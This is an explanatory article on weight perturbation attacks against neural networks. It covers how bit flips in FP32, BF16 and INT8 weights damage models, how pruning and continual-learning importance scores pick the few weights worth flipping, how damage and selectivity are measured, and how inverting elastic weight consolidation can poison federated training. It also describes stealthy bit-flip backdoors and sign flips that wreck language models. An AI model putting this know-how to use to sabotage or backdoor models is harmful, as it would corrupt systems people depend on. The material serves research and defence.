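# Targeted weight perturbation attacks on neural networks using importance scores

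## What is a weight perturbation attack?

A weight perturbation attack deliberately changes a trained neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make the network perform worse or behave in a way the attacker has chosen. A large network has billions of weights, most of which matter very little on their own. An attacker who can find the few that matter a great deal hardly needs to change the rest. Attackers usually find them using importance scores, which estimate how much the network's loss or output would change if a given weight were altered.

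A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training usually starts from random weights. At every step, the training program computes the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples, and the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many steps, the weights settle near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero and small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss.

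An attacker pushes the weights away from that minimum. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, use a standard approximation for what happens to the loss L:

ΔL ≈ gᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

Here Δw is the list of changes to the weights, g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum the first term is close to zero, so the harm a change does depends mostly on the curvature. Suppose an attacker changes a single weight by 0.5. If the curvature for that weight is 10, the loss rises by ½ × 10 × 0.25, or 1.25. If the curvature is 0.1, the loss rises by only 0.0125, a hundred times less. The approximation is reliable only for small changes, so it can't be trusted for attacks that make very large ones.

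Attackers can add noise to weights, set them to zero or reverse their signs. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, distinguish three types of attack: a sparse attack changes a few weights, a continuous attack makes small changes to many, and a structured attack changes whole groups, such as a layer or a filter. Importance scores matter most in sparse attacks, because the attacker has to choose which few weights to change.

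Other attacks on neural networks target the inputs or the training data. An adversarial input is an image or text altered to fool a network whose weights are unchanged. Data poisoning corrupts the training examples, so that ordinary training produces bad weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, and attackers usually plant it by poisoning. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) assigns backdoors to the training stage, weight attacks to the deployment stage (when the trained model is stored in a device's memory), and adversarial inputs to the inference stage (when the model is processing inputs). These categories overlap, because weight perturbation can also install a backdoor. The same paper does this by changing a few stored bits of a trained network. A changed weight stays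 in place for every later use, whereas an adversarial input has to be supplied each time.

### The attacker's position

In published work, attackers gain access to a network's weights through tampered model files, malicious software with system privileges, compromised firmware, peripheral devices that reach memory directly, and induced hardware faults. The attack then depends on what the attacker can read and write, and on their goal.

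An attacker who controls the model file can set any weight to any value. Duan and colleagues assume this kind of access, with the attacker editing the stored weights before the model is loaded. An attacker who relies on hardware faults can make only a few bit flips, each of which changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or back, so Galil and colleagues concentrate on ten flips or fewer. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send their weight changes to a server that combines them. A malicious participant can change the shared weights only through these updates. If the server takes a plain average over 100 participants, it divides each update by 100, so the attacker has to send large changes or keep sending small ones for many rounds.

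What the attacker can read matters because most of the scores used to rank weights by importance depend on more than the weights themselves. To compute a gradient, an attacker has to run the network on some input, and the gradient of the real loss requires real examples with their labels. Bai and colleagues assume the attacker knows the architecture, every weight and its location in memory, and has a small set of ordinary examples. Galil and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and write the weights but has no data and cannot run the model, which leaves cruder scores such as the size of each weight. A slightly stronger version of their attack allows one forward and backward pass on random input.

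Some attackers want the whole network to collapse, so that it does no better than guessing. Others want it to lose one behaviour, or to get one chosen input wrong, while otherwise working normally. Collapse is easier to achieve, but also easier to notice. Bai and colleagues write the second goal as a sum of two losses, with a cap on the number of flipped bits. One loss is for effectiveness (the chosen input gets the wrong label) and the other is for stealthiness (other inputs keep their right labels).

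### How a computer stores a weight

How much one flipped bit can do depends on the number format. *BARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for detecting such changes in AI hardware, lists the common ones: FP32, FP16, BF16 and INT8. The first three are floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest hold a fraction that sets the precise value. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the value it represents is

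(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction / 2²³)

INT8 instead stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the network multiplies by a fixed step size stored for each layer. *TFL* (2026), a study of bit flips in language models, explains that large language models mostly run in the shorter formats because FP32 needs too much memory and computation at their scale.

Take a weight of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. With an INT8 step size of 0.01, it rounds to 16 steps, or 0.16. One flip then has these effects:

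| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Lowest bit flipped | Sign bit flipped | Top exponent bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 0.156250015 | −0.15625 | about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 0.1572 | −0.15625 | about 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 0.1564 | −0.15625 | 10,240 |
| INT8 | no separate fields | 0.17 | −1.12 | none |

Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out how much a single bit flip can change a BF16 weight. Flipping a fraction bit changes the weight by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by exactly twice its size. Exponent flips have no comparable limit. Flipping exponent bit p (counting from zero at the bottom) multiplies or divides the weight by 2 to the power 2ᵖ, which is 2¹²⁸ for the top bit.

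The effect of flipping an exponent bit also depends on the direction of the flip. Changing a 1 to a 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, so the weight changes by at most its own magnitude, while changing a 0 to a 1 enlarges it. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2 in absolute value, which means their top exponent bit is 0 and an attacker can enlarge them by flipping it.

INT8 has no exponent bits to flip. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, quantise weights to 8 bits partly because this keeps the effect of each flip bounded and predictable. The effect can still be large, because the top bit counts for −128 steps and flipping it moves the weight by half the range the format can express.

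Experiments confirm most of this arithmetic. Raghapur and Stamp trained a small recurrent network to recognise Android malware and flipped the lowest bits of every FP32 weight at once. Accuracy barely changed until they flipped 22 bits per weight, which is nearly the whole fraction. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the language model Llama-3.2-1B, in BF16, one bit position at a time. Sign and fraction flips did no significant harm until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, while exponent flips could wreck the model at rates as low as one in a trillion. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a 2026 study of faults during inference, found the same weakness in FP16. The language model Phi scored 62.79 on a set of yes-or-no questions when the top exponent bit flipped, and between 80.46 and 92.89 when any other bit did. The faults in that study were in computed values, and so were most of Ko and colleagues'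 flips, because Llama has far more intermediate values than weights. Both results are therefore better evidence about the formats than about attacks on stored weights.

The size of the change to a weight is still a poor guide to the damage. Galil and colleagues showed that one or two sign flips can ruin large image networks if the attacker picks the right weights. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) had concluded earlier, in *Terminal Brain Damage*, that a sign flip changes a typical weight too little to do severe harm. However, they had tested every bit only on small networks for handwritten digits, and on larger image networks they flipped only exponent bits.

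The number format affects how much a good importance score helps an attacker. Hong and colleagues estimated the chance that a single bit flip makes VGG16, a large image classifier, lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. An attacker who knows the weights and can choose the exact bit succeeds every time. One who can flip the top exponent bit of some weight, without knowing which weight, succeeds about 42% of the time. One who flips a random bit succeeds about 1.3% of the time, on the conservative assumption that only top exponent bits do damage. An attacker who can target the top exponent bit therefore hardly needs an importance score to do moderate harm. The score is more useful when the available changes are smaller, or when the attacker wants a more specific effect than general damage.

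### Catastrophic forgetting

Networks can also lose what they have learned without an attacker. Continual learning trains one network on a sequence of tasks without keeping all the earlier data. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in performance on an earlier task once training on a later one begins. In *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Wiewel and Yang (2019) give the example of a network that learns to translate between English and German, then trains on German and French, and loses essentially all of its English. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, then to add two, and its accuracy on the first set of sums dropped sharply.

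The cause is an unintended weight perturbation. Training on the second task follows that task's gradient, which does not protect the weights the first task relies on.

Wiewel and Yang measured how much each weight contributes to forgetting. They trained a small image network on one task and then another, and split the rise in the first task's loss into a contribution from each weight. The network learned handwritten digits followed by items of clothing in one experiment, digits followed by the same digits with their pixels scrambled in another, and digits a few classes at a time in a third. Averaged over ten runs, the later, fully connected layers accounted for more of the forgetting than the earlier, convolutional ones, and the weights of one convolutional layer slightly lowered the old loss on average. They tested only one small architecture and offer no general explanation, but the results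 suggest that forgetting is spread unevenly across a network, which would help an attacker. Elastic weight consolidation, one remedy for forgetting, limits changes to the weights that score as important for old tasks, and an attacker could use the same scores to choose which weights to change.

### Measuring the damage

The basic measure is relative accuracy reduction, the accuracy an attack removes divided by the accuracy before it:

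(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% has lost 60 percentage points, a relative reduction of 60/80, or 75%. Hong and colleagues call this reduction the relative accuracy drop, and count a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits can cause a relative drop above 10%. Galil and colleagues use the same formula, and also average it over attacks of one flip, two flips and so on up to a limit, so attacks that do more damage in the first few flips score higher.

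This measure depends on how well a model can score by guessing, so figures from different tests are not directly comparable. On a test with four answer choices per question, a model that is only guessing still scores about 25%, so a fall from 80% to that level is a reduction of only 69%. On the ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, a fall from 80% to guessing is a reduction of nearly 100%.

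Selectivity is the extent to which an attack damages the chosen behaviour and leaves the rest intact. If accuracy on a target class falls from 90% to 9% while accuracy on all other classes falls from 80% to 76%, the relative reductions are 90% and 5%. Both figures should be reported, rather than their ratio, which becomes very large whenever the damage elsewhere is close to zero. When Hong and colleagues looked for bit flips that would misclassify one chosen image, they accepted only those that reduced the network's overall accuracy by less than 5%.

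Neither measure means much without a random control, which makes the same number and kind of changes to randomly chosen weights in the same layers. Without one, a striking result could reflect either a good score or a fragile network. Galil and colleagues provide examples of both. Many of the 48 image classifiers they tested lost little accuracy after as many as 100,000 random sign flips, although sixteen lost at least half their accuracy at that count. When a handful of chosen flips destroys the accuracy of one of the sturdier classifiers, the choice of weights must therefore be responsible. The choice also seems to matter for sign flips in the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two chosen flips reduced its accuracy on a set of 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0%, while 27 random ones reduced it only to 70%. With exponent flips in the same model, one chosen flip reduced accuracy to 0%, but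 one random flip reduced it to 6%, or three problems out of 50, so very little of the damage can be attributed to the score.

A random control also needs more than one draw. Ko and colleagues ran 100 trials on Llama-3.2-1B, each with an average of about 1.5 random flips of the top exponent bit, spread over weights and intermediate values. Ten of the trials ended with accuracy near chance. A control based on a single draw could hit one of those ten and make almost any importance score look useless, or miss them and make the score look better than it is.

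## How is the importance of a weight scored?

The most direct way to score a weight is to change it, run the network on a set of examples and record how far the loss rises. This requires a separate run for every weight, which Le Cun, Denker and Solla ruled out as too laborious in *Optimal Brain Damage* around 1990, when their network had about 2,600 weights. Most importance scores are therefore estimates based on derivatives of the loss, which a computer can calculate for all the weights at once.

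### Three kinds of change

The estimates start from the approximation in the previous section. With d for the list of changes, it reads

ΔL ≈ g·d + ½ d·H·d

Le Cun and colleagues simplified this further. They assumed that training had converged, which removes the gradient term. They also assumed that the damage from several changes is the sum of the damage from each. Only the diagonal of H then matters, the entries H_ii that describe how sharply the loss curves along a single weight. The full table has an entry for every pair of weights, about 6.5 million for their small network. What remains is a cost for each weight on its own:

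cost of changing weight i by d ≈ ½ H_ii d²

At a minimum no H_ii is negative, so by this estimate a change can only raise the loss or leave it alone.

The value of d depends on the attack. If θ is the weight's current value, there are three common cases:

- Adding noise of a fixed size s makes d equal to s, at a cost of ½ H_ii s².
- Setting the weight to zero makes d equal to −θ, at a cost of ½ θ² H_ii.
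- Reversing its sign makes d equal to −2θ, at a cost of 2θ² H_ii.

Reversing a sign always costs four times as much as setting the same weight to zero, so the two attacks have the same best targets. Noise can have quite different ones. Suppose a network has three weights:

| Weight | θ | H_ii | Cost of noise of 0.1 | Cost of setting to zero | Cost of reversing sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
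| B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

Adding noise to C does fifty times as much harm as adding it to A, while reversing the sign of A does eight times as much harm as reversing the sign of C. Ranking the weights by curvature gives the right order for noise but the reverse order for sign reversal, and ranking them by size does the opposite. The best score therefore depends on how the attacker plans to change the weights.

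Ranking by size gives the right order for sign reversal here only because of the numbers chosen. If B had a curvature of 2 instead of 1.2, reversing its sign would increase the loss by 1.0, making it the best target of the three, but it would still rank second by both size and curvature. Only the product θ²H_ii would rank it first.

The number format also affects which score works better. Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight reverses its sign. In INT8, flipping a given bit changes a weight by the same number of steps whatever its value. Within one layer, this acts like fixed-size noise, so curvature is the better guide to importance as long as the step is small.

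### Scores devised for pruning

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. It requires ranking the weights to find those that matter least, and an attacker can use the same ranking to find those that matter most. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, so Le Cun and colleagues scored each weight by ½θ²H_ii, where θ is the weight's value and H_ii is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. They computed H_ii by passing second derivatives backwards through the network, much as training does with gradients, which takes about as much computation.

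Later pruning methods tried to improve on the older practice of deleting the smallest weights, which amounts to using the magnitude |θ| as the score. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, point out that this practice assumes the loss curves equally in every direction, in which case magnitude ranks the weights correctly. Galil and colleagues, whose attacker has no data, also use magnitude. They argue that curvature is often roughly constant within a layer, in which case flipping the signs of the largest weights does the most damage.

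Galil and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much the loss rises when the signs of a set of weights are reversed. Under the quadratic approximation, if the curvature is at least μ in every direction, the loss rises by at least 2μ times the sum of the squared weights. Choosing the weights with the largest magnitudes maximises this bound. But Hassibi and Stork noted that a network's curvature table is normally degenerate before much pruning, meaning that the loss does not curve at all in some directions. In such a network, μ and the bound are both zero, so the case for magnitude as an attack score rests on experiments.

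Size alone also cannot be the right measure, because weights can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose all the weights entering such a neuron, including its constant offset, are multiplied by ten, and all the weights leaving it are divided by ten. The network's outputs stay the same, and so does the effect of zeroing any one of these weights or flipping its sign, but the order of the weights by size may change completely. The product θ²H_ii also stays the same, because the curvature H_ii falls by a factor of a hundred when the weight θ grows by a factor of ten.

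Other pruning scores use the gradient, and the simplest is its size, |g|. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives |θg|, a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues used this kind of estimate to prune image networks in 2017. Like θ²H_ii, |θg| is unaffected by rescaling. Both gradient scores take little compute, but a well-trained network's average gradient is close to zero on its training data, so on that data the scores may reflect little more than noise left over from training.

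Galil and colleagues avoid this problem in the stronger, one-pass version of their attack. They take the gradient of the sum of the network's outputs, which training has not driven to a minimum, and score each weight by

|θ| + |gθ + ½ g²θ²|

The squared gradient g² replaces the curvature, so the second part depends only on the product gθ. With these signs, it estimates the effect of doubling the weight. To estimate the effect of flipping the weight's sign, the two terms would have to be −2gθ and 2g²θ². The formula is therefore better understood as a practical mix of magnitude and gradient than as a derivation of a sign flip's effect.

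### Scores devised for continual learning

In continual learning, by contrast, nobody knows in advance how far later training will move each weight, so researchers score weights by how much the loss would rise for a given movement, and the formula omits θ. These scores fit the noise column of the example above. An attacker who used them to choose which signs to reverse would start with C and do an eighth of the damage that reversing A would do. Multiplying a curvature-like score by θ² corrects for this.

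The best-known of these scores is the diagonal of the Fisher information. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind used it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced elastic weight consolidation. For a network that gives label y the probability p(y|x) on input x, it is

F_ii = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

The Fisher score of a weight is an average over inputs x from the task and, for each input, over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. A large score means a small change in the weight shifts the predicted probabilities a lot. For a small change d, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is about ½ d·F·d, the same form as the curvature term in the loss. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zheng,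 2025) uses this relation to justify Fisher scores in language models, but omits the ½, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the same quantity statistically. They treated the weights as uncertain and approximated their probability distribution, given the old task's data, with a bell curve centred on the trained values. The higher a weight's Fisher information, the narrower the curve and the smaller the range of values that would have fit the old data nearly as well.

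The full Fisher matrix, like the full curvature table, has an entry for every pair of weights. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) keeps only the diagonal and estimates it on a random batch of fixed size, which is common practice. For a network with a million weights, keeping only the diagonal cuts storage from a trillion numbers to a million.

An attacker without data might use a weight's size as a substitute for its Fisher information. Whether this works depends on what the network has stored, even in a Hopfield network, a very simple early design that stores patterns of active and inactive neurons. *Local learning rules to attenuate forgetting in neural networks* (Deistler, Sorbaro and colleagues, 2018) derives the Fisher information of a weight w in such a network. When very few neurons are active in each pattern, it is w(1 − w), which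 rises with w over the range where nearly all the weights lie. When half the neurons are active, it is 1/16 − w², so the largest weights carry the least information.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, score a weight by its record during training. At each training step, the weight's movement multiplied by its gradient gives its share of the change in the loss. Summing these products over the whole of training and reversing the sign gives ω, the weight's total contribution to lowering the loss. The score divides this by the square of Δ, the distance between the weight's starting and final values:

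Ω = ω / (Δ² + ξ)

Here ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by Δ² turns the contribution into an estimate of curvature. Suppose a weight starts at a distance of 1 from the bottom of a quadratic bowl with curvature 1.2. Moving to the bottom lowers the loss by ½ × 1.2 × 1², or 0.6, so the score is 0.6, half the curvature. From a distance of 2, the loss falls by 2.4, and the score is still 2.4/4, or 0.6. Zenke and colleagues show that when the weights interact in a quadratic bowl, this relation between score and curvature holds on average over random starting points.

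Real training estimates gradients from small random batches, and the noise usually makes the running sum too large. Implementations also depart from the derivation. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) multiplies the gradient of the current task's loss by the weight's actual movement, which also reflects penalty terms and a cap on gradient size. It then sets any negative score to zero, so that a new task cannot reduce the protection a weight gained on earlier ones.

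Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, point to another error in scores based on movement. If training starts from a pretrained network, a weight can be essential and yet hardly move, in which case its score comes out too low. Their own score ignores the loss and measures how sensitive the network's output f(x) is to each weight:

Ω_i = average of |∂ ‖f(x)‖² / ∂θ_i|

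Here ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared outputs. Training does not minimize this quantity, so its gradient does not vanish, and computing it requires no labels. The gradient of the sum also needs only one backward pass per input, whereas computing a separate gradient for every output would need one pass per output. For a single layer of ReLU neurons, the score reduces to twice the average product of the activities of the two neurons that the weight connects, which needs no backward pass.

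However, the sum of squares can miss changes that matter. Suppose a network gives two classes the scores 3 and 1, and increasing some weight lowers the first score by one unit for every three units it adds to the second, which soon changes the network's answer. The derivative of the sum of squares is 2 × (3 × −1 + 1 × 3), which is zero, so the weight looks unimportant on this input. Averaging over many inputs makes an exact zero unlikely, but a weight that mostly moves score from one class to another can still rank too low. Fisher information avoids this problem because it depends on the predicted probabilities.

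### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Researchers have also proposed a score specifically for large language models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, define it as

WAG_i = −θ_i × ∂ℓ/∂θ_i

where ℓ is the loss on a chosen example. This is the product of weight and gradient used in pruning, with its sign kept. Datta and colleagues acknowledge the connection, and their contribution is to study the product as a measure of importance in its own right.

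The WAG score measures how sensitive the loss is to a proportional change in a weight. If every weight θ_i becomes θ_i(1 + ε_i), with each ε_i small, the loss changes by about −Σ ε_i WAG_i. For a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.05, the score is −0.1, and making the weight 1% larger raises the loss by about 0.001. A weight of 0.1 needs a gradient of 1 to reach the same score. The score is also minus the derivative of the loss with respect to log|θ|, since adding a constant to log|θ| multiplies θ by a constant.

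A further theorem gives the most harmful way for an attacker to distribute small proportional changes across all the weights. If the squares of the ε_i must add up to a fixed total r², the loss rises most when each ε_i is proportional to its weight's score, with the opposite sign. The loss then rises by r times the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

The theorems are much less informative about an attacker who sets weights to zero, because that is a proportional change of −100%, far too large for a first-order estimate. If the estimate did hold, zeroing a weight with a strongly negative score would lower the loss. Yet Datta and colleagues report that language models collapse when the weights with the lowest scores are masked, just as they do when those with the highest are. The score evidently identifies sensitive weights, but its sign does not reliably predict whether removing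 them will raise or lower the loss.

### What an attacker needs for each score

The scores differ more in the access they require than in the computing power.

| Score | Formula | Devised for | Information needed beyond the weights | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | size of θ | pruning | none | sorting |
| Gradient | size of g | general use | labelled examples | one forward and backward pass per batch |
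| Weight × gradient | size of θg | pruning | labelled examples | one forward and backward pass per batch |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½θ²H_ii | pruning | labelled examples | about the same as a gradient |
| Diagonal Fisher information | average squared gradient of log p | continual learning | inputs; labels only for some versions | one backward pass per example, or one per possible label |
| Synaptic Intelligence | ω / (Δ² + ξ) | continual learning | every step of training | no extra passes |
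| Memory Aware Synapses | average size of the gradient of ‖f(x)‖² | continual learning | unlabelled inputs | one backward pass per example |
| Weight-Adjusted Gradients | −θ × gradient | analysing language models | labelled examples | one forward and backward pass per example |

Synaptic Intelligence is the hardest score to obtain. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) reports that it requires storing only two numbers per weight, but the score depends on the training steps, which an attacker who steals a finished model cannot reconstruct. A malicious participant in federated learning can obtain it more easily because it can record its own training steps.

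Labels are easy to obtain for language models, because any ordinary text can be used and the label at each position is the next word or word fragment.

### Squared gradients in place of curvature

Several of these scores use squared gradients in place of the curvature term in the expansion. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains when this works. For the usual losses, the Fisher information equals one part of the curvature, and the remaining part shrinks as the network's errors shrink. If a network fits its data perfectly, the Fisher information equals the full curvature.

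This result applies to the true Fisher information, which averages over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Many programs instead compute the empirical Fisher, which uses the correct label of each training example, as Wang and colleagues do for language models. Using the empirical Fisher can change the ranking of the weights.

Take a network that chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of p. If increasing a weight by one unit moves the network's internal score for the correct label by x, then the true Fisher information on that example is p(1 − p)x², which is also the curvature when the score depends linearly on the weight. The empirical version is (1 − p)²x². Now compare two weights:

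| | p | x | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight used on an easy example | 0.99 | 4 | 0.158 | 0.0016 |
| Weight used on a harder example | 0.90 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.0100 |

The first weight is more important under the true Fisher, but the second is about six times as important as the first under the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher gives higher scores to weights involved in examples that the network still predicts poorly, so an attacker who relies on it may overlook weights that support the network's most confident correct answers.

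Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher only when the model can reproduce the true distribution of labels and has enough data relative to its size. Fitting the data well, which defenders of the empirical Fisher consider sufficient, does not guarantee either condition. Large networks usually have too little data for their size. They fit their training examples almost perfectly, which drives the individual gradients, and therefore the empirical Fisher, close to zero, while the curvature generally stays above zero. James Martens had already warned in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful as a measure of curvature.

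Drawing one label at random from the network's predictions for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher. An attacker who has no labels can also use this method. Computing the true Fisher exactly requires a gradient for every possible label, which is manageable with ten classes but impractical for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every position.

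Common software makes a cruder approximation still. It adds up the gradients of a whole batch and squares the total, because standard tools supply only the sum. Two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 then contribute nothing, although each on its own shows that the weight matters. To see how much these choices matter in practice, van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, ran elastic weight consolidation with five versions of the score. The network learned ten classes of small photographs, two at a time, in 30 runs per version:

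| Fisher calculation | Final accuracy | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.91% | 972 seconds |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57% | 668 seconds |
| One sampled label per example | 83.77% | 817 seconds |
| Empirical | 83.28% | 817 seconds |
| Empirical, squared after summing each batch | 83.38% | 667 seconds |
| No protection | 69.53% | 627 seconds |

Every version recovered most of what the unprotected network forgot. Van de Ven concludes that exact calculation is substantially better, but the evidence is fairly weak. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1 point if the runs are independent. The time saved by using fewer examples is much clearer. With 500 examples, the exact calculation added 41 seconds to training instead of 345, and accuracy barely fell.

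On an easier test with handwritten digits, the batched and exact versions reached nearly the same accuracy, but the batched version needed a penalty setting orders of magnitude larger. A difference in scale like this complicates a defender's choice of penalty strength. It doesn't affect an attacker who needs only the order of the weights, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves that order unchanged.

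### When the gradient is not zero

The curvature scores assume that the network is at a minimum of the loss. That may hold for its training data as a whole, but an attacker often cares about one task or a few examples, where the gradient g can be far from zero. For a small enough change, the gradient term then dominates. If weight A in the earlier example had a gradient of 0.05, adding 0.1 to it would raise the loss by 0.0055, of which only 0.0005 would come from curvature. Subtracting 0.1 would lower the loss by 0.0045, so the attacker has to choose the right direction. Random noise is equally likely to raise or lower a weight, so the gradient term cancels on average and curvature again determines the expected damage.

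Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a score based only on curvature leaves out the gradient, which is the main thing that moves a model's weights when it starts learning a new task. Their score divides the size of the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, with a small constant added for stability. It is close to 1 when all the examples push a weight in the same direction and close to 0 when their pushes cancel out. They use it to choose which 0.1% of weights to train. It is less suitable for choosing which weights to damage, because a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can score nearly as high as one with a large gradient.

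### Several changes at once

Using only the diagonal of H makes no difference if an attacker changes one weight, because d then has a single non-zero entry. Changing two weights adds a term, H_ij d_i d_j, that the diagonal leaves out. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1 and each change by 1. Each change alone increases the loss by 0.5, so the diagonal estimate for both is 1. The full second-order increase is 1.9 if H_ij is 0.9, but only 0.1 if H_ij is −0.9, because the second change then cancels most of the increase from the first.

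Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal Hessian entries in every network they examined. Galil and colleagues also found that weights interact in image networks, whose filters are small grids of weights that detect features such as edges. Flipping the signs of two large weights in one filter often did less harm than flipping one, because the errors partly cancelled. Their attack therefore flips at most one weight per filter, which is a simple way to allow for interactions without calculating them.

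Hassibi and Stork's remedy, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole table. It scores each weight as θ² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. They tested it on a nine-weight network trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each gave a different weight the lowest score, and the network could still do the task only when the weight chosen by Optimal Brain Surgeon was deleted.

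The formula is less useful to an attacker than that result suggests. It gives how much the loss rises when a pruning program deletes a weight and adjusts all the others to compensate, but an attacker doesn't adjust the others. For a single deletion without those adjustments, ½θ²H_ii is the correct second-order estimate of the rise in loss, even when the off-diagonal entries of H are large. The full table of second derivatives helps an attacker mainly in choosing combinations of weights that make each other's damage worse. For a large network, the table is too big to store, since a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries.

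### Large changes

Many attacks change weights by far too much for any of these formulas to be accurate. In the extreme case, an exponent flip turns a weight of 0.156 into about 5 × 10³⁷. With a curvature of 1, the expansion predicts that the loss will rise by more than 10⁷⁵, which is meaningless as a forecast. Sign reversals are milder, but attackers often prefer to reverse the largest weights, so these changes can also be too large.

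Le Cun and colleagues compared their predicted loss with the real loss as they deleted weights from their digit-reading network. The two agreed well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, and then diverged. They attributed the divergence to interactions among the deleted weights and to higher-order terms, which matter when larger weights are deleted. This is encouraging for pruning, which starts with the weights whose removal should matter least. An attacker starts with the weights that have the largest predicted changes in loss, where the approximation has the least support.

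The score does not have to be exact if the attacker can run the network. It can narrow billions of weights down to a few hundred candidates, which the attacker can then test directly in only a few hundred runs.

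## How can catastrophic forgetting be turned into an attack on the weights?

An attacker can cause catastrophic forgetting by inverting elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and moving the weights that EWC is designed to hold in place. The most thoroughly tested attack of this kind is OBLIVION, which poisons a network that many participants are training together. OBLIVION usually makes existing attacks stronger, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from the importance scores.

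### How EWC protects a task

Suppose a network has learned task A, which left its weights at the values θ\*, and must now learn task B without seeing A's data again. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick and colleagues train it to minimise

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + ½λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ\*_i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, F_i is the Fisher information of weight i on task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most to task A. The network can usually still learn task B, because many different combinations of weights do a task about equally well in a large network, and one that suits B probably lies close to θ\*.

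Suppose two weights have Fisher scores of 10 and 0.1, and task B's loss has a curvature of 1 for both and is lowest when each has moved by 1. Ordinary training moves both weights the full distance, which raises task A's loss by about ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.1, or 5.05. With λ = 1, EWC moves each weight only 1/(1 + F) of the way, which is 9% for the important weight and 91% for the unimportant one. Task A's loss then rises by only 0.08, but task B's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.42 instead of to zero.

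Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. If D_A and D_B are the data for the two tasks, then

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

Here log p(D_B | θ) is minus the loss on task B, and log p(D_B) does not depend on the weights. All the information about task A is therefore in p(θ | D_A), the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data. EWC approximates that distribution with the bell curve introduced earlier, whose logarithm is a quadratic. Reversing the sign of this quadratic gives the penalty with λ = 1. For a third task, EWC adds a second penalty of the same form.

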